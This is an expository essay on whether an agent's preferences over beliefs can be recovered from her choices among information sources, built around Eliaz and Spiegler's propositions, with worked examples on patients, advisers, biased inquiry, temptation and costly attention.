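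It is possible to say exactly how much survives. Suppose the observer knows how an agent ranks every source at one interior prior, meaning a prior that gives every state a positive probability. Then he knows u up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a term c·z. (The probabilities in z sum to one, so c·z can also be a constant. With two states it is any straight line.)

To see why, let u and w be two functions that both fit the ranking. A coin toss between two sources is itself a source, and its value under either function is the average of theirs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem then implies that, for some positive number a and some number b, the value of every source under w is a times its value under u, plus b, much as Fahrenheit is calculated from Celsius. Define h(z) = w(z) − a·u(z). The average of h is b under every source.

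Take any posterior z. We can build a source that leaves the agent at z with some small probability t and otherwise identifies the state. It must produce certainty of state i with probability pᵢ − t·zᵢ, so that the posteriors average to the prior. None of these probabilities is negative if t is small enough, because every pᵢ is positive. Write hᵢ for the value of h at certainty of state i. This source and full information must give h the same average:

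t·h(z) + Σ (pᵢ − t·zᵢ) · hᵢ = Σ pᵢ · hᵢ.

Cancelling the common terms and dividing by t leaves h(z) = Σ zᵢ · hᵢ. So h is linear, and w is a·u plus a linear term. (An agent who is indifferent between all sources needs separate treatment, but there the same step applied to u itself shows that u is linear.)

On a graph for two states, the observer learns how an agent's curve bends away from the straight line joining its ends, but not whether that line slopes up or down. Ann's line is z and Ben's is −z. Subtracting each agent's line from their curve leaves the same function for both, z(1 − z).

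The observer can measure this function by finding sources between which the agent is indifferent. At a prior of 0.5, Ann is indifferent between a source that leaves her belief at 0.3 with probability 0.32 and one that leaves it at 0.8 with probability 0.42. Each source otherwise reveals the state. Because we have subtracted the line, the function is zero at certainty, so its height at 0.3 must be 0.42/0.32, or about 1.31, times its height at 0.8. This matches the true heights, 0.21 and 0.16. Ben is indifferent between the same two sources.

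If the model is correct, choices at further priors add no information about u. The agent's ranking of all sources at one interior prior already determines u's curvature everywhere, because for any posterior, some source leads to it with a small probability. For example, the patient with a prior of 0.2 might have been averse to all tests or only to some of them. The observer could have found out which without changing her prior, by offering her sources that sometimes led to beliefs above 0.8.

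An agent's choices at more priors do test the model. If her choices at 0.2 and at 0.7 imply differently shaped curves, no single u can explain both. But these additional choices cannot recover the missing term, because at any given prior it adds the same amount to every source. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that no choice between sources can reveal how an agent ranks two distinct posteriors, because a source never lets her exchange one posterior for another while keeping everything else the same.

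Measuring how strongly Ann prefers one source to another does not help either. The utility she would give up to avoid a source is a difference between two averages, in which c·p cancels. Whitmeyer likewise recovers a decision-maker's utility only up to a payoff that does not depend on the action.

### The missing term as a set of state constants

Suppose Ben were sure to receive a gift of 2 units of utility in state 1, whatever he learned or did. At belief z, the gift would add 2z to his expected utility, bringing the total to 2z − z², the same as Ann's. Their utilities therefore differ only by the expected value of a set of state constants, 2 in state 1 and 0 in the other state. An agent who will get the gift whichever source she chooses has no reason to consider it when choosing.

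Observers of persuasion face the same indeterminacy. According to *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), if a set of utilities fits the information that a persuader chooses to provide, it still fits after we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add any amount to those in each state, even if the amount differs between states. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor's choice of investigation shows that the prosecutor wants convictions, but not whether the prosecutor would rather the defendant were guilty or innocent.

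State constants also appear in earlier work on state-dependent utility, where a person may value money or other goods more in one state than in another. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition. She gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Her bets on his recovery therefore reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value money if it happened.

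Tsakas avoids this problem by having her bet on something she has no other stake in. Suppose her husband is in a trial that gives him either a drug or a placebo with equal probability, and she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. She bets on whether he had the placebo, once assuming he recovers and once assuming he does not. These bets reveal that she gives the placebo a probability of 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the known 0.5, so she must give recovery an overall probability of 0.2. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1, the belief Tsakas wanted to find.

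Once her beliefs are known, her choices among ordinary bets reveal how much extra money is worth to her in each state. Tsakas uses her utility function to define what it means for her to prefer that her husband recover, but this requires an assumption beyond what her bets reveal. Adding a constant to her utility in one state doesn't change which bets she chooses, since she receives it whether she wins or loses. Someone who dreads an illness might still value extra money more when ill than when healthy, because of the medical bills.

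### Relaxing the premises

Opposite tastes can lead to opposite choices if agents don't maximize expected utility. Suppose they value a source at half the average utility of its posteriors plus half the utility of the worst one. Let a leftist have utility z and a rightist −z, where z is their belief, and let both have a prior of 0.5. The left-leaning paper can leave them at 2/3 or 0, and the right-leaning paper at 1 or 1/3. The leftist gets 0.25 from the left-leaning paper and about 0.42 from the right-leaning one, so she prefers the right-leaning paper, whose worst report still leaves her at 1/3. The rightist gets about −0.58 from the left-leaning paper and −0.75 from the right-leaning one, so he prefers the left-leaning paper. An observer who knew the rule could tell the two readers apart, but one who assumed that people read what they want to hear would mistake each for the other.

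Not every departure from expected utility makes these two readers rank sources differently. They again rank all sources identically if they care about their average utility minus a penalty for its standard deviation. Eliaz and Spiegler are doubtful about departing from expected utility at all, because they see no convincing grounds for choosing one non-expected-utility theory of beliefs over another.

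The premise that u depends only on the final belief matters less. Suppose Ann now enjoys any rise in z but minds a fall twice as much as she enjoys an equal rise. Ben enjoys any fall but minds a rise twice as much as he enjoys an equal fall. By the martingale property, the average rise under any source equals the average fall, G. Ann and Ben therefore both value the source at G − 2G = −G, so they make the same choices. In general, if u depends on the prior as well as the posterior, we can add a different linear term at every prior without changing any choice. The observer then knows even less, since a ranking at one prior no longer determines the ranking at another.

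The proof requires only that the agent's average belief be the same after every source, which is a weaker condition than the martingale property of Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) studies agents who distort the Bayesian posterior by scaling it and adding a constant, such as an agent who always ends up halfway between the Bayesian posterior and 0.5. Her average belief is halfway between her prior and 0.5 whatever source she picks, so linear terms still cancel. But if she keeps her prior undistorted when she consults nothing, her decision whether to consult anything can reveal something about the slope of u.

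Eliaz and Spiegler show that the result fails for an agent who treats every report as if it came from a perfectly accurate source. At even odds, the left-leaning paper has a 0.75 chance of making this agent certain that the left is correct, and the right-leaning paper has a 0.25 chance. A reader who wants to believe in the left therefore picks the left-leaning paper, and one who wants to believe in the right picks the other. Choices also reveal the strength of the preference. Suppose u is 0 when the reader is certain that the right is correct and 1 when the reader is certain that the left is. If a reader at even odds is indifferent between reading no paper and reading one that reports "left" with probability 0.6, then u(0.5) is 0.6.

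They think the most reasonable way forward is to give up Bayesian updating, and they argue that economists who let agents care about their beliefs should probably also let them reason imperfectly. The example is extreme, though, since this agent would accept a coin toss as proof. It also assumes that she correctly predicts how she will react to each source. An agent who misreads reports but expects to read them correctly will choose the same sources as a Bayesian, so her choices won't reveal the slope of u either.

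The remaining premise, that the observer sees only choices among sources, is the easiest to give up. A patient who pays for a treatment shows that she would rather be healthy, but this does not by itself show that she wants to believe she is healthy.

### Choosing evidence for a favoured hypothesis

Philosophers have asked whether a fully rational agent could choose evidence that shifts her belief on average. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), Salow imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do, and notes that he might talk mainly to people who are likely to think well of him. Derek Parfit had similarly suggested that a person trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid those by atheists. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if he expects the claim to have more support afterwards than it has now.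 He argues that nobody can knowingly set up such an inquiry.

His argument depends on what the inquirer already knows about how the evidence reaches him. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew it would present the incriminating facts. If those facts are weaker than she expected, they should make her less confident of guilt. Likewise, someone who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain facts that are awkward for the theory of evolution, and has allowed for them. The book can move him towards creationism only if its case is better than he expected, so he cannot expect beforehand that it will.

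Salow sets aside some methods that clearly work but rely on bad reasoning or lost information. For example, a person can print the case against a claim in an ugly font, or arrange for a flattering message to arrive after he has forgotten asking for it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example of bad reasoning from the witch trials, where accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed. If both outcomes would raise a probability, it should have been higher to begin with.

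Some inquiries look biased even though the average of the person's possible final beliefs equals the initial belief. Salow discusses a person who gathers evidence until his probability of being popular passes 0.9. If he starts at 0.5, his chance of reaching 0.9 is at most 5/9, and the chance of ending with a lower probability keeps the average at 0.5. Heese and Chen, in *Fishing for Good News*, report a similar pattern among people deciding whether to act selfishly. They were more likely to stop looking after information suggesting that the selfish act was harmless than after information suggesting that it was harmful.

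A person who stops seeking information at 0.9 may not like holding that belief. Suppose his utility is 0 when z, the probability he assigns to being popular, is below 0.9, and 1 otherwise. Subtracting 2z gives a new utility function that equals −0.8 at 0.9 and 0 when he is certain he is unpopular. With this function, he would much rather be certain he is unpopular than be at 0.9. By Eliaz and Spiegler's proposition, he makes the same choices with either function, so he still stops at 0.9.

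Salow's conclusion depends on what he calls the access principle, the view that a person's evidence always settles what is and is not part of that evidence. Many externalist philosophers deny this. They think someone who sees a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who sees a white wall under a red light lacks that evidence and cannot tell that he lacks it.

Salow shows how to exploit this with an example in which he asks a friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. If the externalists are right, looking at the wall gives him conclusive evidence when he is popular and no evidence when he is not. His probability that he is popular starts at 0.5 and either rises to 1 or stays the same, for an average of 0.75. Salow finds it absurd that anyone could boost his self-esteem this way, and concludes that he learns only that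 the wall appears red. He also proves, under standard Bayesian idealisations, that biased inquiry is possible if and only if the access principle fails. He accepts that some readers will find the principle harder to believe than the possibility of biased inquiry.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, explores that alternative. In his example, a person is 99% confident that a wall is genuine, meaning both red and made of sandalwood. She gives a probability of 0.5% to a white sandalwood wall under red light, and 0.5% to a red wall of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. On the externalist view, if the wall is genuine, she learns both facts by looking and smelling. If the colour is fake, she learns only that the wall is sandalwood, and if the scent is fake, she learns only that it is red. In either of those cases she can rule out only one of the two deceptions, and her confidence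 that the wall is genuine rises to about 99.5%. Her confidence therefore rises in every case, and she knows beforehand that it will. If such inquiries are possible, the linear term no longer cancels. Someone who wanted to believe that the wall was genuine would have a reason to inspect it, and someone who dreaded believing it would have a reason not to.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) argues that rational people can predict which way their opinions will move when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is not obvious. Dorst imagines Haley, who has seven seconds to look at an incomplete word. The word has a completion if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. Dorst thinks that a completion is easier to recognise than its absence, so Haley should expect her rational probability of heads to end up above 0.5 on average.

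The forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the Bayesian position against Dorst. A Bayesian would also learn from finding nothing. If Haley finds a completion 60% of the time when there is one, she has a 0.3 probability of becoming certain of heads. Otherwise, her probability of heads should fall to about 0.29, which keeps the average at 0.5. This calculation requires Haley to know how good she is at such puzzles and to be sure whether she has found a word. If she is rightly unsure about either, and Dorst is correct about what follows, then someone who hopes to believe in heads has a reason to look at the puzzle that someone who hopes to believe in tails lacks.

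## Patterns of information avoidance that utility over beliefs cannot explain

If one utility function over beliefs, u(z), fits an agent's choices of source, many others do too. But Eliaz and Spiegler also describe three familiar-sounding ways of avoiding information, write each as a ranking of sources at every prior, and prove that no u(z) can produce those rankings if the agent is Bayesian.

### The patient, the manager and the student

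The first example is a patient who wants accurate tests when she is fairly sure she is healthy but avoids them when she is fairly sure she is ill. One test is more accurate than another if it is at least as likely to give the correct report in both states, healthy and ill, and more likely in at least one. Given any two such tests, she prefers the more accurate one when her probability of being healthy is close to 1 and the less accurate one when it is close to 0.

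The second example is a manager who asks for his employees' opinions only when he is confident that they will not change his mind. He prefers more accurate advice if his prior is close to 0 or 1, and less accurate advice if it is close to 0.5.

The third is a doctoral student whose thesis is either good or poor. An objective adviser always tells her which. A lenient adviser always praises a good thesis and occasionally praises a poor one. A tough adviser always criticises a poor thesis and occasionally criticises a good one. She prefers the lenient adviser to the objective one, and the objective one to the tough one, as long as the biased advisers seldom make mistakes. Eliaz and Spiegler also tell this story about a reader who prefers a left-leaning newspaper to an objective one, and an objective one to a right-leaning one.

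Each of these people sometimes prefers a garbling to the original. Someone who wanted information only for making decisions would never do this. The natural explanation seems to be that they have feelings about their beliefs. The patient dreads learning that she is ill, the manager dislikes changing his mind, and the student wants to think well of her thesis. Eliaz and Spiegler draw these examples from everyday experience and introspection, but offer no data showing that people's complete rankings look like this.

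### Why a taste for full information cannot depend on the prior

Their second proposition is about full information. Suppose an agent likes full information at least as much as every other source whenever she is nearly certain of one particular state. Then the same is true at every prior. Likewise, if she likes full information no more than any other source whenever she is nearly certain of one particular state, that is also true at every prior.

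To prove this for two states, let z be the patient's probability of being healthy. Subtracting a straight line from u changes none of her choices, so we can set u to zero at z = 0 and z = 1. Full information always leaves her with one of these two beliefs, so it gives her an expected utility of zero at every prior.

Now suppose that at priors close to 1 she likes full information at least as much as any other source. Pick any belief x between 0 and 1, and a prior p that is above x and close to 1. Consider a test that reports either "all clear" or "unclear". If she is ill, it always reports "unclear". If she is healthy, it reports "unclear" with probability

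x(1 − p) / (p(1 − x)).

By Bayes' rule, "all clear" makes her certain that she is healthy and "unclear" leaves her at exactly x. Her posteriors must average to p, so the probability of an "unclear" report is (1 − p)/(1 − x). Since u(1) is zero, the test is worth

u(x) · (1 − p)/(1 − x).

By assumption this is no better than full information, which is worth zero, so u(x) cannot be positive. Since x can be any belief, u is never positive. The average of u over a source's posteriors is therefore not positive for any source or prior, so no source is better than full information. The proof for an agent who likes full information least is the same with the signs reversed. With more than two states, Eliaz and Spiegler use a source in which one report leads to belief x and every other report identifies the state.

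The priors do not have to be close to certainty. From a prior of 0.6, a test can leave the patient at either x or 1 for any x below 0.6, or at either x or 0 for any x above 0.6. Without a test, she stays at 0.6. These options reveal the sign of u at every belief. So if full information is her favourite source at one prior strictly between 0 and 1, it is her favourite at every such prior.

This rules out the preferences of both the patient and the manager. When the patient is confident that she is healthy, she prefers the more accurate of any two tests, so she likes full information best. She should then also like it best when she expects to be ill, but that is when she likes it least. The manager likes full information best when he is nearly certain, so he should also like it best at even odds, but he does not.

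Full information is equivalent to taking the "unclear" test and then, if the report is "unclear", taking a second test that resolves the remaining uncertainty. A patient who would refuse that second test at a belief of x should therefore prefer to stop after the first. Many real patients might ask to be told everything while they feel confident, but refuse the second test once the first result is worrying. The model cannot represent these patients, because u(x) is the same whether a patient has just had bad news or has believed x all along.

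### Refusals that the model allows

The proposition is easy to misread as saying that nobody with utility over beliefs could accept a test when confident of health and refuse it when afraid of illness. In fact, a patient with the following utility does so:

u(z) = z(1 − z)(0.5 − z).

This is zero at both certainties, positive when she is more likely to be ill, and negative when she is more likely to be healthy. (Adding z would make it rise all the way from 0 to 1, so that she always preferred to believe she was healthy, without changing any of her choices.) Her options at two priors are worth:

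| Prior probability of health | No test | Full information | A vaguer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.036 | 0 | 0.00625 (leaves her at 0.25 or 1) |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0 | −0.00625 (leaves her at 0.75 or 0) |

She prefers a full test to no test at 0.9, but no test to a full test at 0.1. The proposition applies to the last column, so at 0.9 she must like some source better than full information. The vaguer test in the table is one such source. It reports "unclear" to everyone who is ill and to one in 27 healthy people. She has a 13.3% chance of an "unclear" report, which would leave her at 0.25, where u is about 0.047, so the test's value is 0.133 × 0.047, or 0.00625. At 0.1, full information is not the source she likes least.

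Utility over beliefs can accommodate the manager in the same way. If his utility from belief z is z(1 − z)[z(1 − z) − 0.16], he accepts full information when his prior is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and refuses it in between. But at a prior of 0.9, he would get more expected utility from an adviser who sometimes left him at even odds and otherwise made him certain (0.0045) than from full information (0). This preference is odd for someone who is supposed to dislike having his confidence shaken.

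An observer who sees only whether people accept or refuse a full test can therefore never refute the model. Each choice shows only whether u is positive or negative at the person's prior, and some continuous u fits any finite list of such signs. Two observations would be enough to refute the model if one involved a partial test. If a patient refuses a full test at a prior of 0.25, u(0.25) must be positive. But if, at a prior of 0.9, she strictly prefers a full test to one that leaves her at 0.25 or 1, u(0.25) must be negative.

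The model also allows the full reversal when the available tests are weak. The patient's u is convex above 0.5 and concave below it, so she prefers more accurate tests among those that cannot take her belief below 0.5, and less accurate tests among those that cannot take it above 0.5. The contradiction arises only if, at a belief of 0.9, she also prefers more accurate tests when they might convince her that she is ill.

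Eliaz and Spiegler therefore claim more than they have shown when they conclude that the model cannot account for "commonly observed" attitudes to information. We commonly observe people accepting some tests and refusing others. But the proposition depends on a confident patient preferring full information to any vaguer test, which is much harder to observe.

### Lenient and tough advisers

The student ranks full information neither first nor last, so the second proposition does not apply to her ranking. The third proposition shows that no u can produce this ranking either, if she holds it at every prior above 0.5 and for all biased advisers whose error rates are below some fixed limit.

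Let z now be the probability that the thesis is good, and again set u to zero at both certainties. Suppose the lenient adviser praises one poor thesis in ten and the tough adviser criticises one good thesis in ten. A student with a prior of 2/3 consults the lenient adviser. Criticism would make her certain that the thesis was poor, which is worth zero. He gives praise with probability 0.7, and it raises her belief only to 0.95 because he also praises some poor theses. Since she prefers him to the objective adviser, u(0.95) must be positive.

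Now suppose her prior is 0.995 and she consults the tough adviser. Praise would make her certain that the thesis was good, which is again worth zero. Criticism would probably be a mistake, so it would lower her belief only to 0.95. Since she prefers the objective adviser to this one, u(0.95) must be negative, which is a contradiction. The lenient adviser's praise and the tough adviser's criticism leave her with almost the same slight doubt (exactly the same if her prior here is 200/201), and a utility over beliefs cannot make that doubt both better and worse than certainty.

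The result seems wrong because we expect someone who wants to hear praise to choose the adviser who gives more of it. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that leniency has two effects. For a student with a prior of 2/3, they are:

| Share of poor theses praised | Chance of praise | Belief after praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A more lenient adviser praises her more often, but she learns less from his praise. Her expected belief is 2/3 in each row, as the martingale property requires. More leniency may therefore make her better or worse off, even if u rises all the way from 0 to 1. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that we intuitively consider the first effect and overlook the second.

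This result is also limited, because the contradiction arises only when the student is very confident. A student with u(z) = z(1 − z)(z − 0.7) values the lenient, objective and tough advisers at 0.008, 0 and −0.030 if her prior is 2/3 and the error rates are one in ten. She ranks them in that order at every prior from 0.5 to 0.95, and for all smaller error rates too. But at a prior of 0.995, she prefers the tough adviser to the objective one. An observer who never met a student that confident could explain every choice with the model.

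### Models of patients with a fixed prior

Eliaz and Spiegler criticise two models of patients, both of which hold the patient's prior fixed. They say this is why these difficulties did not arise in either model.

In the first, by Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, a patient decides whether to learn her diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Her later health will be s − l(s, t), where s is the best health that her diagnosis allows and l(s, t) is the harm from choosing treatment t if it is not the right one. Her feelings today depend on the health she expects, through an increasing function u. Let L be the average harm if she chooses the treatment without knowing the diagnosis. She stays away from the doctor if

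u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s] − L),

where E stands for an average over the possible diagnoses. The left side is the cost of anxiety and the right side is the benefit of better treatment. If u is concave, either may be larger. But if treatment can restore her to perfect health whatever the diagnosis, no diagnosis is bad news and she always goes. Nor can anxiety stop her from taking precautions that require no diagnosis, such as using sunscreen.

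Kőszegi proves that a patient will almost never avoid the doctor when all the possible diagnoses are close together. Suppose her health will be either ε above average or ε below it, with equal probability. Take u(H) = H − H²/2 for health H below 1, and let the harm from a wrong treatment be 0.2 times its distance from the right one. The loss from anxiety is then ε²/2, and the benefit of treatment is 0.2ε + 0.02ε². When ε is 0.1, these are 0.005 and 0.020, so she goes. When ε is 0.8, they are 0.32 and 0.17, so she stays at home. Anxiety therefore keeps patients away only in serious cases, the reverse of what a calculation of medical costs and benefits would predict. Kőszegi mentions a report that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor, but only to motivate the model, and he does not claim that it supports the model's specific predictions.

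Kőszegi's theorem does not imply that a patient who is 99% sure she is healthy will take the test, because she may still have a 1% chance of terrible news, which is not small news in this sense.

In his second theorem, he shows that a patient willing to see some doctor will want to see the best one available. Someone prepared to learn a lot would also accept a little more. He proves this for a patient whose aversion to information is the same at all levels of expected health, whose harm is proportional to the error in treatment, and whose doctors' readings differ from the true diagnosis by bell-shaped noise. He notes that if her aversion varied with expected health, she might want some information but not a lot.

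Eliaz and Spiegler's second proposition shows why the restriction on the doctors also matters. Suppose there are finitely many possible diagnoses, and a patient would visit a perfectly informed doctor at one prior but refuse at another. At the first prior, she must prefer some vaguer doctor to the perfectly informed one, but the vaguer doctor's errors need not be bell-shaped.

The second model is by Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*. A patient is waiting for an operation, and only her doctor knows whether it is a low-risk or a high-risk one. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, a survey of work on doctors and patients, set out the formulas. If z is the patient's probability that the operation is low-risk, and her prior is 0.5, the utility of her feelings before the operation is

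az − b(z − 0.5)² or az + b(z − 0.5)²,

where b is positive and a is positive or zero. The minus sign describes a patient who would rather wait to find out, and the plus sign one who wants to know now.

A kind doctor would like to tell the second patient everything and the first nothing. But if he has good news for the first patient, silence would leave her belief at 0.5, which is worth a/2, while the news would give her a − b/4. If a is greater than b/2, he does better by telling her. She knows this, so she would take his silence to mean bad news, and he ends up informing both kinds of patient.

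A patient's choice among sources can never reveal the size of a, because the term az is linear in her belief z and the average of her possible beliefs is the same whichever source she chooses. The doctor knows the state, so for him that average depends on what he tells her, and the size of a determines what he does. This gives one reason for Caplin and Leahy's conclusion that ordinary revealed preference cannot settle how much an expert should tell.

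When the prior is 0.5, we cannot tell whether the 0.5 in the formula is a fixed number or the patient's prior, but the difference does not affect choices among sources. If we replace 0.5 with the prior p, the squared term becomes z² − 2pz + p², and at any given prior, every term except z² has the same average under every source. On either reading, one kind of patient prefers less information at every prior and the other prefers more. Neither switches between the two, whereas the patient and the manager in the examples do.

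### Wanting some information but not all of it

The strongest case for the model's flexibility comes from Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*. They argue that attitudes to information can be more varied than Kőszegi's results suggest. Their agent faces a good outcome w₁ or a bad outcome w₂, each with probability 0.5, and chooses the accuracy q of a test that is equally reliable in both states. She then takes an action, and loses the square of the distance between it and the ideal action for the true state. Her best action is the average outcome given her belief, so her expected loss is

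q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₂)².

The loss falls to zero as q rises to 1. Her feelings are a concave function of what she expects after the loss, so greater accuracy helps her act but also spreads out her expectations. Barigozzi and Levaggi show that she may choose no information, full information or something in between. She chooses something in between only if the two outcomes are less than 1 apart and her aversion to information is neither too weak nor too strong.

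In their numerical example the outcomes are 0.55 and 0.023, and the utility of expecting x is x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means a greater aversion to information. Working out their formula gives:

| Aversion γ | No information | Best accuracy | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.7109 | 0.7117 (q about 0.80) | 0.7062 |
| 0.40 | 0.6665 | 0.6706 (q about 0.91) | 0.6688 |

If an observer offers these two agents only a full test or no test, one refuses and the other accepts, and the observer doesn't learn that both would prefer an imperfect test. The gains from an imperfect test are small, though, and in Barigozzi and Levaggi's simulations, agents with utility of this form preferred one only when w₂ was close to zero.

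Barigozzi and Levaggi also find that Kőszegi's result about small news depends on how harm grows with error. If the harm is proportional to the error, then as the possible outcomes draw together, the benefit of treatment shrinks more slowly than the loss from anxiety, and the patient eventually goes to the doctor. If the harm is proportional to the square of the error, both shrink at the same rate. In the example with outcomes ε above or below average, the benefit becomes roughly ε², while the loss is ε²/2 times the patient's aversion to information at the average outcome. If that aversion is above 2, she refuses a full test however little is at stake. Barigozzi and Levaggi consider both forms of harm realistic, so we cannot tell from the model alone whether anxious people will avoid small news.

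They conclude that giving anxious people partial information may do them good. In 2003, Caplin and Eliaz similarly proposed making bad results on AIDS tests less informative, so that fear would deter fewer people from testing.

None of this contradicts Eliaz and Spiegler's propositions. Barigozzi and Levaggi keep the prior at 0.5 throughout, which they name as the main difference between the two approaches. Together, the results lead to a prediction that neither paper tests. At even odds, the agent with γ = 0.40 prefers a full test to none, but prefers a 91% accurate test to both. If her utility over beliefs stays the same as her prior changes, then at every prior short of certainty she must prefer some vaguer source to full information.

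## Other reasons for declining free information

An agent who turns down a free source, or strictly prefers a garbling to the original, cannot be a Bayesian who wants information only for decisions. Any part of that description may be false, so her choice does not establish that she has preferences over her beliefs. She may not maximise expected utility over outcomes, or may not trust herself to act on the report as she would now wish. The report may be tiring to read, or may show whether a decision she has already made was right. She may care how her beliefs change rather than what they end up being. Or she may not update by Bayes' rule.

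The anxious patient with a concave utility over beliefs refuses a report even when she has nothing to decide or regret and she can understand the result without effort.

### Extra weight on certainty

Expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom, which means that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after we mix both with the same chance of some third outcome. Eliaz and Spiegler cite work by Wakker (1988) and by Safra and Sulganik (1995) showing that people who violate this axiom may dislike information, even if they care only about what happens to them.

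Suppose a woman values a lottery by averaging its prizes, but counts any prize worse than the lottery's own value twice, because it would disappoint her. A certain £30 is worth 30 to her. An 80% chance of £40 is worth (0.8 × 40)/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 26.7, so she prefers the certain £30. Now suppose she chooses between the same two options, but her ticket has only a 25% chance of being valid. Choosing the £30 gives her a 25% chance of £30, worth 4.29, and choosing the lottery gives her a 20% chance of £40, worth 4.44, so she now prefers the lottery.

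A clerk offers to tell her whether the ticket is valid before she chooses. If it is valid, the £30 will be certain and she will take it. She can foresee this, and today she values the resulting 25% chance of £30 at only 4.29. She would rather not hear from the clerk, because the news would lead her to a choice she now likes less.

We can test this explanation by letting her commit to a prize in advance. The clerk's news then can't change her choice, so she no longer minds hearing it, whereas the anxious patient would still object. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* cites a more general result by Li and Zhou (2016), that Blackwell's ranking of sources holds for almost all uncertainty-averse agents if they can commit to their actions beforehand.

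The test fails if she evaluates uncertainty in two steps, first valuing her prospects after each possible report and then applying the same rule to those values. Suppose she has an even chance of winning £100 and no choices to make. Her prospects are worth 33.3 with either no information or full information. An 80% accurate report would leave her with prospects worth either 66.7 or 11.1, and she values an even chance of each at 29.6. She would refuse that report, and a utility over beliefs could also explain her ranking of these three options.

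However, no utility over beliefs could explain how she ranks coin tosses between information sources. Under any u(z), a coin toss between two sources is worth the average of their values. She is indifferent between full information and none, so she should also be indifferent between a toss between full information and the test and a toss between no information and the test. But she values the first toss at 31.5 and the second at 31.1.

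In *Preference for Information*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (1996) look for the conditions under which an agent likes information for its own sake, when she has no choices to make. They also give several conditions under which this liking restores Blackwell's result, so that she always prefers the more informative source, whether or not she can act on it.

### Ignorance as self-control

A person may also distrust her later choices because she knows she will be tempted. Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) studies someone deciding whether to consume a good that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm for free, but cannot commit to what she will consume or learn in the future.

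Suppose a woman will be offered a cigarette tomorrow. Smoking it would give her 1 unit of immediate pleasure and later do her either 1.5 or 3 units of harm, with equal probability. Today she counts pleasure and harm equally, so she hopes not to smoke in either case. Tomorrow she will count the later harm at half its size. Without more information, she will expect 2.25 units of harm, count them as 1.125, and abstain. If she learns that the harm is 1.5, she will count it as 0.75 and smoke, which she regards today as a loss of 0.5. By today's valuation, free information about the harm would therefore leave her 0.25 units worse off on average.

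Like the manager and the doctor in Jakobsen's model, her two selves want to act at different beliefs. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance makes all her successive selves strictly better off than complete learning would.

Her choices among sources would not reveal this motive. Let z be the probability that the harm is 3. Tomorrow she will smoke if z is below 1/3, so today her value for that belief is −0.5 − 1.5z below 1/3 and zero above it. Someone with no chance to smoke, but whose feelings about each belief followed the same curve, would choose the same sources. We could tell them apart by letting each of them make a binding promise not to smoke. After promising, the smoker would have no reason to avoid the report, but the other person still would.

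Ignorance can also make indulgence easier. In *Strategic self-ignorance* (2016), people who give too much weight to the present avoid learning about future harm so they can enjoy themselves without guilt. In an accompanying experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories. This motive does involve a preference over beliefs, since the guilt depends on what the person knows. People with this motive would eat more when they stay ignorant, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer stays ignorant in order to abstain.

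### The effort of paying attention

A report that costs nothing to obtain may still take time and effort to understand. De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, model an agent who picks a menu of actions today and decides tomorrow how much to learn before choosing from it. The value of menu F is

V(F) = max over sources π of [b(F, π) − c(π)],

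where b is the expected payoff from choosing well after π, and c is the cost of attending to it.

They assume that learning nothing has zero cost, that a more informative source never costs less, and that a random mixture of two sources never costs more than the average of the two. They prove that, under these assumptions, the amounts an agent would pay for different menus reveal the whole cost function. An agent who finds attention costly will pay more for menus from which she can choose well without learning much. She would also rather find out which of two decisions she faces before studying than have to study for both.

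In the earlier problem with the actions Left, Safe and Right, the 90% test was worth 0.475 and the clerk's garbled letters were worth 0.05. If the effort of reading either one lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, she will read the test result and leave the letter unopened. But she wouldn't give up anything to stop the letter from arriving. Someone who feared its contents might, especially if she expected to open it or hear about it from someone else. An agent may also prefer a short summary to a long report, even though the summary is a garbling of the report, because someone else has done the work of condensing it.

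Menu choices alone cannot distinguish effort from dread. Suppose an agent has a concave utility over beliefs, u, and a prior p. Information costs her

c(π) = u(p) − Σ Pr(r) · u(z after r).

This cost satisfies all three assumptions. It is zero if she learns nothing, it never falls as the source becomes more informative, and the cost of a coin toss between two sources is exactly the average of their costs. If u is proportional to entropy, the cost is the expected reduction in entropy times a constant, a standard measure of attention costs introduced by the economist Christopher Sims. An observer who recovers this cost function still does not know whether the agent finds reports tiring or upsetting. Since hearing the result in one word would remove most of the effort but not the dread, he could find out by having someone read it to her that way.

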